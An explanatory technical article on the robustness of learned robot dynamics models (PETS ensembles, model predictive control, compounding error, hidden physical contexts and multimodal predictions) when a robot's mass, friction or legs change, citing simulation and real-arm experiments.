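# Robustness of learned dynamics models to changes in a robot's physics

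## What is a learned dynamics model, and how does a robot act on one?

A learned dynamics model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action. The robot gathers the training data by moving and recording what happens. A planner can then use the model to test thousands of possible movements before the robot makes any of them. This approach is a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Model-free methods instead learn a policy, a rule that maps states directly to actions, without predicting the next state, and they usually require far more data.

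A learned dynamics model reflects the physics that held while the robot gathered its data, including the body's weight, the ground's grip and the motors' response to commands. If a leg fails or someone adds a load, the model's predictions become wrong, and so do the plans based on them. Robustness here means how well prediction and control hold up after such a change. The experiments that defined the subject date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly use simulated robots. A dynamics model is also called a transition model or, when it works on compressed observations such as encoded camera images, a world model.

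### From recorded movements to a predictor

At each time step the robot is in a state s, a list of numbers such as joint angles, joint velocities and the position of the torso. It applies an action a, typically a torque at each motor. It then moves to a new state s′, which depends on its body and surroundings. This step is called a transition. A reward function r(s, a) scores each step. For a simulated runner, the score is usually forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The return, which is the total reward from one trial, is the usual measure of performance.

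Together these make up a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition law p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A dynamics model is a learned approximation of p.

Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, trained such a model in a way that later work largely kept. They let simulated robots move at random and cut the recordings into examples, with the pair (s, a) as input and the change s′ − s as the target. They predicted the change because two states a hundredth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a network that merely copied its input would already be close. Training then minimises the squared error, averaged over all recorded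 transitions:

½ ‖(s′ − s) − f(s, a)‖²

Random movement visits different states from purposeful running. So once the robot has a first model, it plans with that model, adds the resulting transitions to the data and trains again, and this loop improved performance markedly. Training takes little data by the standards of reinforcement learning. Under four hours of random movement was enough for each simulated body, and Nagabandi and Kahn (2017), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics*, report using 17 minutes of data for a six-legged robot ten centimetres long.

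A network of this kind returns a single next state and gives no hint of how far to trust it. The common alternative returns a Gaussian, that is, a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the state. Its loss, for each of those numbers, is

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ²

The first term penalizes an error more heavily when the network has predicted a small variance. The second penalizes large variances, which keeps the network from avoiding the first penalty by predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the variance is held constant, the loss reduces to squared error, as Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) point out about their own baseline in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

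### The probabilistic ensemble

The variance predicted by a single network captures noise in the system itself, but not the uncertainty that comes from having too little data about some region of states. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, accounted for both by training five Gaussian networks, each on its own random resample of the data. The networks' predictions are similar near the training data and tend to diverge far from it, so the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of the uncertainty caused by limited data.

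The method is called PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. It uses trajectory sampling to predict several steps ahead. The planner starts with 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by drawing a next state from the Gaussian predicted by one network in the ensemble. Depending on the variant, a particle either switches networks at random at every step or keeps the same network throughout. After some steps, the particles show the range of futures that are plausible under the ensemble.

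On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched the eventual performance of two leading model-free algorithms, using an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization. Chua and colleagues also compared variants of the method. On every task except the simplest, the full ensemble of Gaussian networks performed best and a single network trained with squared error performed worst. How the particles moved between networks mattered much less. PETS became the usual baseline for later work on changing physics, though two of its properties make it less suited to that use. First, the variance a Gaussian network predicts is arbitrary outside the training data. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or grow without limit, and had to clamp it to the range seen in training. Second, the variant in which each particle keeps the same network assumes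 that the true dynamics do not change over time, so the ensemble represents uncertainty about a single, fixed set of dynamics.

### One cycle of planning

In model predictive control (MPC), the robot uses the model's predictions to plan a short sequence of actions, executes the first one and plans again. The steps below describe one cycle, with settings from *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2020).

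1. The robot reads its current state.
2. The planner draws 200 candidate action sequences, each 30 steps long, from a probability distribution over sequences.
3. The model rolls each candidate forward. The state it predicts after the first action becomes the input for the second, and so on to the thirtieth.
4. The reward function scores every predicted step. The sum over the 30 steps, averaged over the particles, is the candidate's score.
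5. The planner shifts its distribution towards the best-scoring candidates and draws again, for five rounds in all.
6. The robot executes only the first action of the resulting plan, throws the rest away and returns to step 1.

Five rounds of 200 candidates make 1,000 sequences, or 30,000 predicted steps. Seo and colleagues use 20 particles for each candidate, which brings the total to 600,000 predictions per action. Unlike a simulator, a robot can't pause while the planner computes. Chua and colleagues put the limit at about 50 milliseconds per decision, because fewer than 20 decisions a second is undesirable.

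The refinement in step 5 is the cross-entropy method. A simpler method, random shooting, draws all candidate sequences at once from a uniform distribution and takes the best. To compare the two fairly, Chua and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. With 2,500 sequences each, the cross-entropy method (five rounds of 500) did much better than random shooting on HalfCheetah. Random shooting is still used for tasks with few actions. Lee and colleagues use it with 1,000 sequences for balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, and use the cross-entropy method for the walking robots.

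The planning horizon should be neither too short nor too long. A planner with a very short horizon is greedy and can move the robot into a position from which it cannot recover. Over a long horizon, the errors in each predicted step feed into the next until the prediction is far from what would happen. Nagabandi and colleagues found that a medium horizon worked best. To make HalfCheetah follow a path, they planned ten steps of 0.01 seconds each, or 0.1 seconds ahead. PETS can plan further ahead because its particles spread out with each predicted step, so the distant, unpredictable part of the plan loses its influence on the choice of action.

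Replanning makes a mediocre model usable. Each cycle starts from the state the robot has actually reached, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over into the new plan. Replanning doesn't change the model, however, so if the physics has changed, its predictions will keep being wrong in the same way.

This approach assumes that the designer writes a reward function the planner can evaluate at any predicted state. Such a function is easy to write for forward speed and harder for many household tasks. Because the reward is separate from the model, one model can serve many goals. Nagabandi and colleagues trained one model for each robot body, then had the robot follow curves and make U-turns by changing only the reward. The separation also makes changed physics simpler to study, because when a leg fails, the goal and the reward function stay the same and the error comes from the model's predictions.

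### Context, the part of the physics that the state leaves out

A state made of joint angles and velocities does not include how heavy the legs are or how slippery the floor is. These hidden conditions are called the context, written c. Each context has its own transition law, p_c(s′ | s, a), so a robot that operates in many contexts may encounter a family of laws. When c is unknown, the Markov property fails for the state the robot can observe. The last second of movement then helps predict the next state, because the way the body responded provides information about c.

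The idea goes back to Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. Their examples are a player who picks up an unfamiliar bat, a hand holding a cup with an unknown amount of liquid, and a driver in a strange car. Learning each from scratch would be wasteful, since a few numbers, such as the bat's length, account for all the differences. They add a set of possible hidden parameters, and a prior distribution over them, to the Markov decision process. Each task begins with one value drawn from the prior. Given that value, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process with its own transition law.

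Another option is to treat c as an unobserved part of the state and solve the resulting partially observable decision process, but such problems remain hard in continuous, high-dimensional settings. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris simplified the problem by assuming that the hidden parameters stay fixed for the whole task and that the agent knows when a new task begins. Both assumptions are reasonable for bats, but neither holds when a leg breaks in mid-stride.

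Later definitions loosen these assumptions. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) assumes only that conditions stay constant over short stretches of movement, and the robot gets no signal when they change. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) covers two agents acting together. Its hidden parameter can change during an episode according to its own transition law, and can also affect the reward.

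In a factory, the designer may be able to supply the context's value by weighing the payload and measuring the floor. "Unspecified dynamics" are the physical conditions of deployment that neither the designer nor the robot knows in advance. Seo and colleagues give the example of a robot sent out into the world, which may lack information about features of the terrain it has to cross.

### The standard test

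Researchers test robustness mostly on a few simulated bodies, nearly all in the physics engine MuJoCo. The simplest is CartPole, a cart that must move left and right to keep a pole upright. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner with seven rigid links and six motorised joints. Ant has four legs, 13 links and eight joints, and SlimHumanoid is a simplified human figure with 17 motors. The last three are rewarded for moving forward as fast as they can with little effort.

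At the start of each training episode, the experimenter draws a context, such as a multiplier on the mass of every link, from a fixed list. The model trains on transitions from all these episodes together. For testing, the experimenter draws from a second list of related contexts that shares no values with the first. Researchers usually report the average return across these unseen contexts. Lee and colleagues split the second list into a "moderate" range just outside the training values and an "extreme" range further out.

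| Body and changed quantity | Training | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, force of a push | 5 to 15 | 3, 3.5, 16.5, 17 | 2, 2.5, 17.5, 18 |
| CartPole, length of the pole | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.80, 0.85 |
| HalfCheetah, multipliers on mass and on joint damping | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.40, 0.50, 1.50, 1.60 | 0.20, 0.30, 1.70, 1.80 |
| SlimHumanoid, multipliers on mass and on joint damping | 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.60, 0.70, 1.50, 1.60 | 0.40, 0.50, 1.70, 1.80 |

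For Ant, Lee and colleagues multiply the mass of two legs by a factor and divide the mass of the other two by the same factor. They train on factors from 0.85 to 1.0. Their paper lists 0.20 to 0.40 as moderate and 0.40 to 0.60 as extreme, which puts the moderate values further from the training range than the extreme ones. They probably swapped the two entries by mistake.

The meaning of "unseen" differs from paper to paper. Seo and colleagues train HalfCheetah on masses of 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and test on 0.1, 0.15, 2.75 and 3.0, without separating the test masses into moderate and extreme tiers. If both groups express mass as a multiple of the standard body's mass, as seems likely from the values, most of the masses that Lee and colleagues consider extreme fall within the range that Seo and colleagues train on. Returns from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same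 body and method.

The other common change is a crippled leg, a leg or joint whose motors no longer respond to commands. In the CrippledAnt test of Seo and colleagues, one of three legs fails in each training episode, and the fourth fails in the test. Unlike a mass of 2.75, which is slightly beyond 2.5 on a single scale, the failure of the fourth leg is not a more extreme version of the first three failures.

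The timing of the changes also varies. Both Lee and colleagues and Seo and colleagues hold the context constant for the whole episode, up to 1,000 steps, which gives a model time to identify the change. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a harsher test in which a randomly chosen leg of the ant fails every 15 seconds of simulated time, so what the robot has learned about its body soon goes out of date.

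## Why does a change in the physics make model-based control fail?

After the physics changes, the model still predicts the next step using the old dynamics, so its prediction is wrong. This error grows over the planning horizon, and the planner tends to pick action sequences whose reward the model overestimates. Replanning at every step corrects only some of these errors.

### From one wrong prediction to a wrong trajectory

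Small changes in the physics can spoil a model's next-step prediction. Lee and colleagues report that even a minimal change in the pole's mass did this on CartPole. On HalfCheetah, they found that the prediction error of PETS, a probabilistic ensemble, rose quickly once the body mass left the training range.

Over the planning horizon, each error feeds into the next prediction, an effect known as compounding error. Suppose each single prediction is off by at most ε, and one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L. After H steps the error is at most

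ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

For L above 1, this sum is roughly εL^H / (L − 1), the form given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With H = 30, the limit is about 9.6ε if L is 0.9, 30ε if L is 1 and 164ε if L is 1.1. A one-step error that is harmless on one body can therefore be ruinous on another.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) observed this dependence directly in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. They trained networks on simple artificial systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves, the prediction error soon levelled off. The error grew sharply as the systems approached instability, and in unstable systems it diverged too fast to plot. Stability affected the error more than the type of network or the training method did. This is a problem for legged robots and balancing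 tasks, which are unstable without constant correction.

Lambert and colleagues tested their models on the same physics that had produced the training data. A change in the physics adds a different kind of error, which is often in the same direction at every step. Suppose a robot's stride shrinks from 10 centimetres to 8 on a slippery floor, but the model still predicts 10. After 30 strides, the prediction is 60 centimetres too far ahead. Independent random errors of 2 centimetres per stride would partly cancel, typically leaving the prediction about 11 centimetres off.

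### The planner selects what the model overrates

A candidate plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward, and the search cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers call the resulting selection of overestimated plans model exploitation. For example, suppose 1,000 candidates would all truly earn 10, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The winning candidate will have a predicted reward of about 13.2, and the extra 3.2 comes entirely from model error.

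Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on published world models by executing the planner's current plan after every round of its search. On the Wall task, which requires moving through a door between two rooms, the cross-entropy method solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost of its plans kept falling. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

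Limiting every action to the range seen in training helped only partly. When Tian and colleagues did this, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 37% on Wall. It stayed at 16% on a cube-moving task because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The errors in these experiments came from training, not from a change in the physics. On Wall, many arose because position labels in the data disagreed with the camera frames. A change in the physics adds errors that can mislead the planner, often about the plans it used to prefer. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for a fast gait that relies on all four legs and 6 for a slow gait that hardly uses the left front leg. If that leg fails, the true rewards might become 3 and 5, but the planner will still choose the fast gait. Underestimated rewards are harder to notice, because if a lighter load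 makes some gait better than predicted, the planner never tries it and the robot gathers no data that would correct the model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true dynamics rank them the other way round. It proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. If policies may also vary with time, any model that does not exactly reproduce the true ranking reverses at least one pair of policies, except in cases where every policy earns the same reward. The proof does not establish how much a reversal reduces reward, or whether a given planner will encounter one.

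### When replanning rescues a wrong model

Take a robot that moves along a line. Its position is s, its action is a, and the true law is s′ = s + b·a, where b is the strength of its motor. The model has the same form but uses the value b̂. To reach a goal g in one step, the controller picks the action that the model predicts will work:

a = (g − s) / b̂

The robot actually moves by b·a, so the remaining error e = g − s becomes

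e′ = (1 − b/b̂) e

The controller replans from the new position, and the same factor applies again. The table shows this for a robot that starts 8 centimetres from its goal.

| b/b̂ | Possible cause | Factor per step | Error in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, the model is correct | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | Motor at half strength | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 0 | Dead motor | 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
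| 2.5 | Much lighter load | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
| −0.5 | Reversed motor at half strength | 1.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |

Replanning brings the robot to its goal whenever b/b̂ lies between 0 and 2. The model can therefore be badly wrong about how far an action moves the robot, as long as it predicts the right direction and the true movement is less than twice the predicted one. At a ratio of 0, the robot doesn't move and the controller repeats the same command forever, while at 2.5 the robot overshoots the goal by more each time.

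Reaching the goal eventually may not be enough, because a robot rewarded for speed loses reward during every slow correction, even at a ratio of 0.5. Unstable tasks also leave less room for error. If the robot's distance from its balance point grows by half at each step without control, and the model predicts that growth correctly, the factor becomes 1.5 (1 − b/b̂). The ratio must then lie between one third and five thirds for the robot to stay balanced. A motor at a quarter of its expected strength would therefore let a pole fall, although it would still get the robot to its goal on flat ground.

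An unmodelled constant push causes a different problem, an offset that remains however often the robot replans. Let the true law be s′ = s + b·a + d, where d is the push, and suppose the model has b right but omits d. Each time the robot replans, the controller aims exactly at g and the robot lands at g + d. If the motor is also at half strength, the robot settles 2d from the goal. A legged robot that has lost a leg on one side drifts in this way. At each step it plans a straight course from its present position, and the uneven push moves it sideways again. A controller that accumulated its past errors could cancel the push, but plain MPC does not track them.

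The example also assumes that the robot can always take the action it needs, but real motors have limits. If the largest available action moves the robot by less than d, the robot cannot hold its position even with a perfect model. And if it falls over before the next planning cycle, a new plan may come too late.

### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The simulation lemma relates the error in a single prediction to the error in predicted long-term reward. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. The value V of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

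Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution of next states and the true one. This distance is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place: 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If each reward lies between 0 and R_max and the reward function is known, then for every policy

|V − V̂| ≤ γ δ R_max / (1 − γ)²

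where V̂ is the value computed with the model. At each step, a share δ of the probability goes to the wrong states. The most this can cost is all future reward, R_max/(1 − γ), discounted by one step. Adding up that cost over all steps brings in the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound on the value error is 99. No policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a model that is 99% right at every step. Guaranteeing a value error of at most 1 would require a δ of about 0.0001.

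Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the proof adds a new error of δ at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1, the largest possible probability. Their corrected bound is about 49.7 for the same numbers, and they show that no smaller bound holds in general. In an example of their worst case, a robot earns 1 per step while it stands and nothing once it has fallen, and the floor becomes slippery enough to make it fall for good with probability 0.01 at each step. A model without the slip predicts a value of 100, but the true value is about 50.3.

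The lemma shows that small errors can be disastrous over long horizons, not that they usually are. Its error measure, total variation distance, also doesn't reflect how far a wrong prediction is from the truth. In a system without randomness, a prediction that is one millimetre out has a total variation distance of 1, the same as one that is ten metres out. The robot with the half-strength motor has δ = 1 and still reaches its goal. Bounds that depend on the size of the prediction error, such as the one with the factor L, describe such cases better.

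The lemma bounds the difference between one policy's predicted and actual value, but doesn't directly bound what a robot loses by acting on its plan. Lobel and Parr note that using the model's best policy instead of the truly best one loses at most twice the value error, which here gives a bound of 99.5 out of 100.

The square in the denominator explains why many methods keep predicted trajectories short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites it as the reason some of them roll the model forward for fewer than ten steps. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* extends the analysis to tasks that can change within an episode. It proves that short rollouts branching from states the robot has visited can have a tighter guarantee than rollouts run entirely inside the model. The proof assumes that training and operation draw on the same set of tasks, so it does not cover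 a failure that never occurred in training.

### Why an ensemble may give no warning

PETS measures its uncertainty by how much its networks disagree. A broken leg doesn't change this disagreement for a given state and commanded action, because those are the networks' only inputs. Suppose five networks predict that a certain push will move the robot forward by 9.9 to 10.1 centimetres. If the leg then fails and the same push from the same state moves the robot only 2 centimetres, the networks will still predict 9.9 to 10.1. They agree closely because they were trained on plenty of data for that push, all of it from a working leg.

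The same gap affects other monitors that depend on recorded commands. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a motor fault can make the robot's action differ from the recorded command. Hidden conditions outside the robot's body can cause a similar problem. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), on automated driving, warns that hidden vehicles may cause no disagreement in an ensemble that predicts only what the car can observe.

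Disagreement may rise later, when the damaged robot reaches postures that are rare in the training data. By then the robot has already acted on bad plans, and the disagreement reflects the unfamiliar posture rather than the change in physics.

Recent measurements on world models also cast doubt on disagreement as a guide to ordinary prediction error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error when the actions resembled those of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. This is a problem for planning because a planner's early candidates are largely random. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that, in a common type of recurrent world model, disagreement stopped tracking the accumulated error over long rollouts, so the model overestimated rewards.

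*TRIAGE* (2026) detects changed dynamics more directly, by measuring the difference between the ensemble's average prediction and the observed next state. In the example above, that difference would jump from about 0 to 8 centimetres at the first push. The test works only after the robot has acted, and a single large error isn't enough to identify which condition has changed, because one action can have several outcomes depending on the hidden context.

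### How much performance is lost

In 2020, Lee and colleagues measured the drop in return on the ranges of altered bodies described earlier. The plain model in their comparison is a single network trained with squared error. Each figure is the average return over five training runs.

| Body and method | Training range | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, plain model | 177 | 125 | 106 |
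| CartPole, PETS | 194 | 171 | 143 |
| HalfCheetah, plain model | 1,561 | 1,027 | 687 |
| HalfCheetah, PETS | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| Ant, PETS | 1,183 | 1,075 | 857 |
| HalfCheetah with a crippled joint, PETS | 1,847 | 1,917 | 1,228 |

PETS lost 54% of its return on HalfCheetah in the moderate test and 67% in the extreme one. It still beat the plain model in every column, so the ensemble improved control without making it robust. Both methods were trained on a range of masses and damping values, so some variety in training did not prevent the drop in return.

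The size of the loss depended heavily on the body. PETS lost only 9% on Ant in the moderate test. With a crippled joint, its moderate score was slightly higher than its training score, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Model error is not always the cause of a lower return, because a heavier body may run more slowly under any controller. On HalfCheetah, though, PETS with an added context encoder reached 7,087 on the same altered bodies, so most of the loss in the moderate test came from the model.

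Recent world models have the same weakness. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) studied DreamerV3, a world model that trains a policy on predicted trajectories instead of planning with MPC. They varied the friction under a simulated two-legged walker, and the policy's reward fell from about 650 at a friction coefficient of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. They also measured how far the motion departed from a constant-velocity path. The departures grew in the simulator as the floor became more slippery, but stayed the same in the model's predictions. The model received only five time steps of data at the new friction level, less than one full stride, which may have been too little to detect the slip. The result also comes from only one body and two quantities, the walker's height and vertical speed.

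The steepest drop was on a real robot arm. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026), the arm pushed a box to a marked position using a pretrained world model that predicts encoded camera images. The arm succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, but it never succeeded with a hidden weight on one side of the box, and it succeeded in only one of 30 trials with a cloth under half of the track. The success rate of a policy without a world model also dropped to zero in a simulated version of the hidden-weight test. The criterion is strict, since a trial fails if the box turns by more than about 25 degrees, and an off-centre weight makes it turn.

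The planner in this experiment looked only one step ahead and replanned after every action, so compounding error over a long horizon can't explain the failure. The one-step predictions were wrong in a way that replanning did not correct.

Suliga and colleagues also found that a lower average prediction error does not guarantee better control. In simulation, they trained one small correction network on pushes of the normal box and another on pushes of the box with the hidden weight. On the weighted box, control succeeded 6% of the time with the first correction and 72% with the second. Yet the first correction had reduced prediction error 95% as much as the second for the side camera, and 72% as much for the wrist camera. Most of the error that both corrections removed was a general mismatch with little bearing on the task. The small amount of error specific to the weighted box seems to have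 made the difference, though the experiment does not show what that error was.

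## Why can one action have several possible outcomes?

Two robots in the same state can respond differently to the same action because the state leaves out the context, such as one robot's failed leg or the other's heavy load. If a model trains on data from both robots without information about the context, a single state and action will have several possible outcomes. Their distribution is multimodal, meaning it has several separate peaks. Most dynamics models predict one outcome with some spread around it, and that outcome may be a movement that neither robot makes.

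### How hidden contexts produce separate peaks

Suppose context c occurs with probability p(c), and the next state in that context follows the law p_c(s′ | s, a). The overall probability of a next state is the sum of its probabilities in each context, weighted by how common the context is:

p(s′ | s, a) = ∫ p(c) p_c(s′ | s, a) dc

A distribution of this form is called a mixture. When the number of contexts is finite, the integral is a sum. For instance, if each of an ant's four legs is equally likely to fail, the mixture combines four distributions, each with a weight of one quarter.

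The weight p(c) is exact only if the state and action are independent of the context, as at the start of an episode. After that, the correct weight is p(c | s, a), because robots in different contexts tend to reach different states. If heavy runners seldom reach top speed, the data at top speed will come mostly from light ones, so the heavy contexts will add little to the mixture there.

Seo and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated ants. They started every ant in the same position, crippled a different leg in each, and applied the same action with a little random noise. The ants' next positions fell into separate clusters, one for each crippled leg. The simulator is deterministic, so ants with the same crippled leg ended up in slightly different positions because of the added noise. The clusters were separate because the ants had different crippled legs.

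The researchers found several peaks in the outcomes in all six of their test environments. In each, they recorded a trajectory with the standard body, then applied the same actions in the same states after changing the mass, the length or which legs worked. Where they changed the mass, the peaks are separate partly because of the test values they chose. If HalfCheetah's mass could take any value in its training range instead of only four, the outcomes would probably form one continuous range. The crippled ant is a better example of separate outcomes, because there is nothing halfway between one failed leg and another.

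However, different contexts do not always produce separate peaks. Two equally likely Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ merge into a single peak unless their means are more than 2σ apart. The number of peaks also depends on the action. If an action uses only the left front leg, the ant will respond in much the same way whichever of the other three legs has failed, so the four contexts produce only two peaks.

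### What a single prediction does with two peaks

Suppose a push moves half of the robots one unit to the right (+1) and the other half one unit to the left (−1). If a network predicts the value m, its average squared error is

½(1 − m)² + ½(−1 − m)² = 1 + m²

This is smallest at m = 0, so the network learns to predict that the robot will stay where it is, which never happens. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same fault in an earlier network that predicted frames of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The ghosts choose a direction at random at each junction. The network averaged the possible directions, so the predicted ghosts blurred until they disappeared within a few frames.

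A network that predicts a Gaussian does little better. The best fit to the two outcomes has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It correctly indicates that the outcome is uncertain, but its density is highest at 0, and 38% of its samples fall within half a unit of 0. Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side. The average of the two routes goes through the obstacle, and a single Gaussian puts much of its probability there.

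An ensemble has the same problem if all its networks train on pooled data from both contexts. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas explain in *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (2021) that each network's random resample contains examples from every peak, so each network learns the same average. With 10,000 recordings of the push, the networks' predictions would typically differ by only about 0.01, even though the movement they predict never happens.

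Kégl and colleagues also measured how much worse a planner does when its model loses the peaks. They used Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two links and a motor at the joint between them. The recorded angle of a link jumps between −π and π as the link passes the top, so near that point a model has to allow for two very different next values. The team compared several models using the same random-shooting planner. In the table, 100% is the planner's score with a perfect model and 0% is the score of random actions.

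| Model | Raw angles | Sines and cosines of the angles |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of ten Gaussians | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| PETS | 71.5% | 99.2% |
| Deterministic network | 70.3% | 96.3% |

A second type of mixture network scored 96.3% on raw angles when the planner sampled from the whole mixture, but only 70.9% when the planner used the mixture's mean. The planner therefore has to use the separate peaks that the model predicts. Predicting sines and cosines removed the jump, so the model no longer needed several peaks. The experiment covers only one system, and its peaks came from how the angles were represented, not from a hidden context. It shows that averaging over peaks can make planning worse, but it doesn't measure the effect for a robot with a broken leg.

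Like mixture networks, networks that take a random hidden variable as input can represent several peaks, because different draws of the variable can produce different outcomes. Moerland and colleagues tested such networks on an artificial function with one, two or three branches. The networks reproduced the branches and predicted a single outcome where the function had only one.

### Chance in the world and ignorance of the context

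Several peaks can also arise from real chance, as with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. A robot cannot predict that kind of outcome however much it learns, but it can find out which of its legs has failed. The law of total variance separates the two sources of uncertainty:

Var(s′) = E_c[Var(s′ | c)] + Var_c(E[s′ | c])

The first term is the average variance within a context, which comes from chance. The second is the variance of the contexts' average outcomes, which comes from not knowing c. If each push in the example also had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variance would be 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. Once the robot knows c, the second term disappears, which removes 99% of the variance and leaves one narrow peak.

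Chua and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and would vanish with infinite data. Ignorance of the context fits neither category well. A million more recordings from the same mix of robots would leave both peaks in the distribution of outcomes, but one recording from the robot now in use could remove one of them.

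*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) classifies uncertainty from not knowing a hidden variable as aleatoric. This is reasonable for a variable that changes unpredictably at every step, such as a gust of wind. It is misleading for a broken leg, because researchers usually treat aleatoric uncertainty as something a robot cannot reduce, and Chua and colleagues note that exploring to reduce it gains nothing. A robot that attributed the effects of its broken leg to chance would therefore have no reason to test its legs.

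A prediction for a single step can't distinguish real ambiguity from a lack of data. A fair coin and a robot that always veers to the same unknown side both give two equally likely outcomes on the first trial. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the general point that joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together, can tell the two cases apart. For a planner, those outcomes are the successive steps of a trajectory.

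### One context for the whole imagined trajectory

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates joint prediction with two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of heads. Under the second, the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both beliefs give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first and 1 in 3 under the second.

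When a robot's context is fixed, every push moves it by the same amount, either +1 or −1. After ten pushes, it ends at +10 or −10, each with probability one half. If the model instead draws +1 or −1 afresh at every step, each one-step prediction has the right probabilities, but the steps mostly cancel. The final positions spread around 0 with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. About two thirds of the imagined trajectories end within two units of the start, and 2 in 1,024 end at either of the true positions.

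In symbols, the correct prediction for a trajectory of H steps is

∫ p(c) [p_c(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p_c(s_H | s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})] dc

The integral over contexts is outside the product over time steps, so the context stays fixed within each imagined trajectory. Redrawing the context at every step would put a separate integral inside each factor, and the imagined robot could then have a different broken leg at each step.

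This can make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose the robot must stay within five units of its starting point. Ten pushes are certain to take it past that limit, but the model that redraws at each step gives a risk of about 13%. The gap between the true distance and the predicted spread widens as the plan gets longer. After 30 pushes the robot is 30 units from its starting point, but the model's predicted positions have a standard deviation of only 5.5 units.

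Wen and colleagues prove a related guarantee for decisions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss from choosing with an approximate joint prediction is at most √(2D). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, taken over the whole sequence of outcomes. For the repeated push, D is 0 over one step and about 6.2 over ten. The ten-step bound is about 3.5, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1, so even a perfect one-step model has no guarantee for the whole plan.

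Of the two particle schemes in PETS, TS1 redraws each particle's network at every step, and TS∞ keeps the same network for the whole trajectory. TS∞ lets Chua and colleagues separate what they call aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They measure the aleatoric part by the average spread among particles that share a network, and the epistemic part by the spread between the networks' averages.

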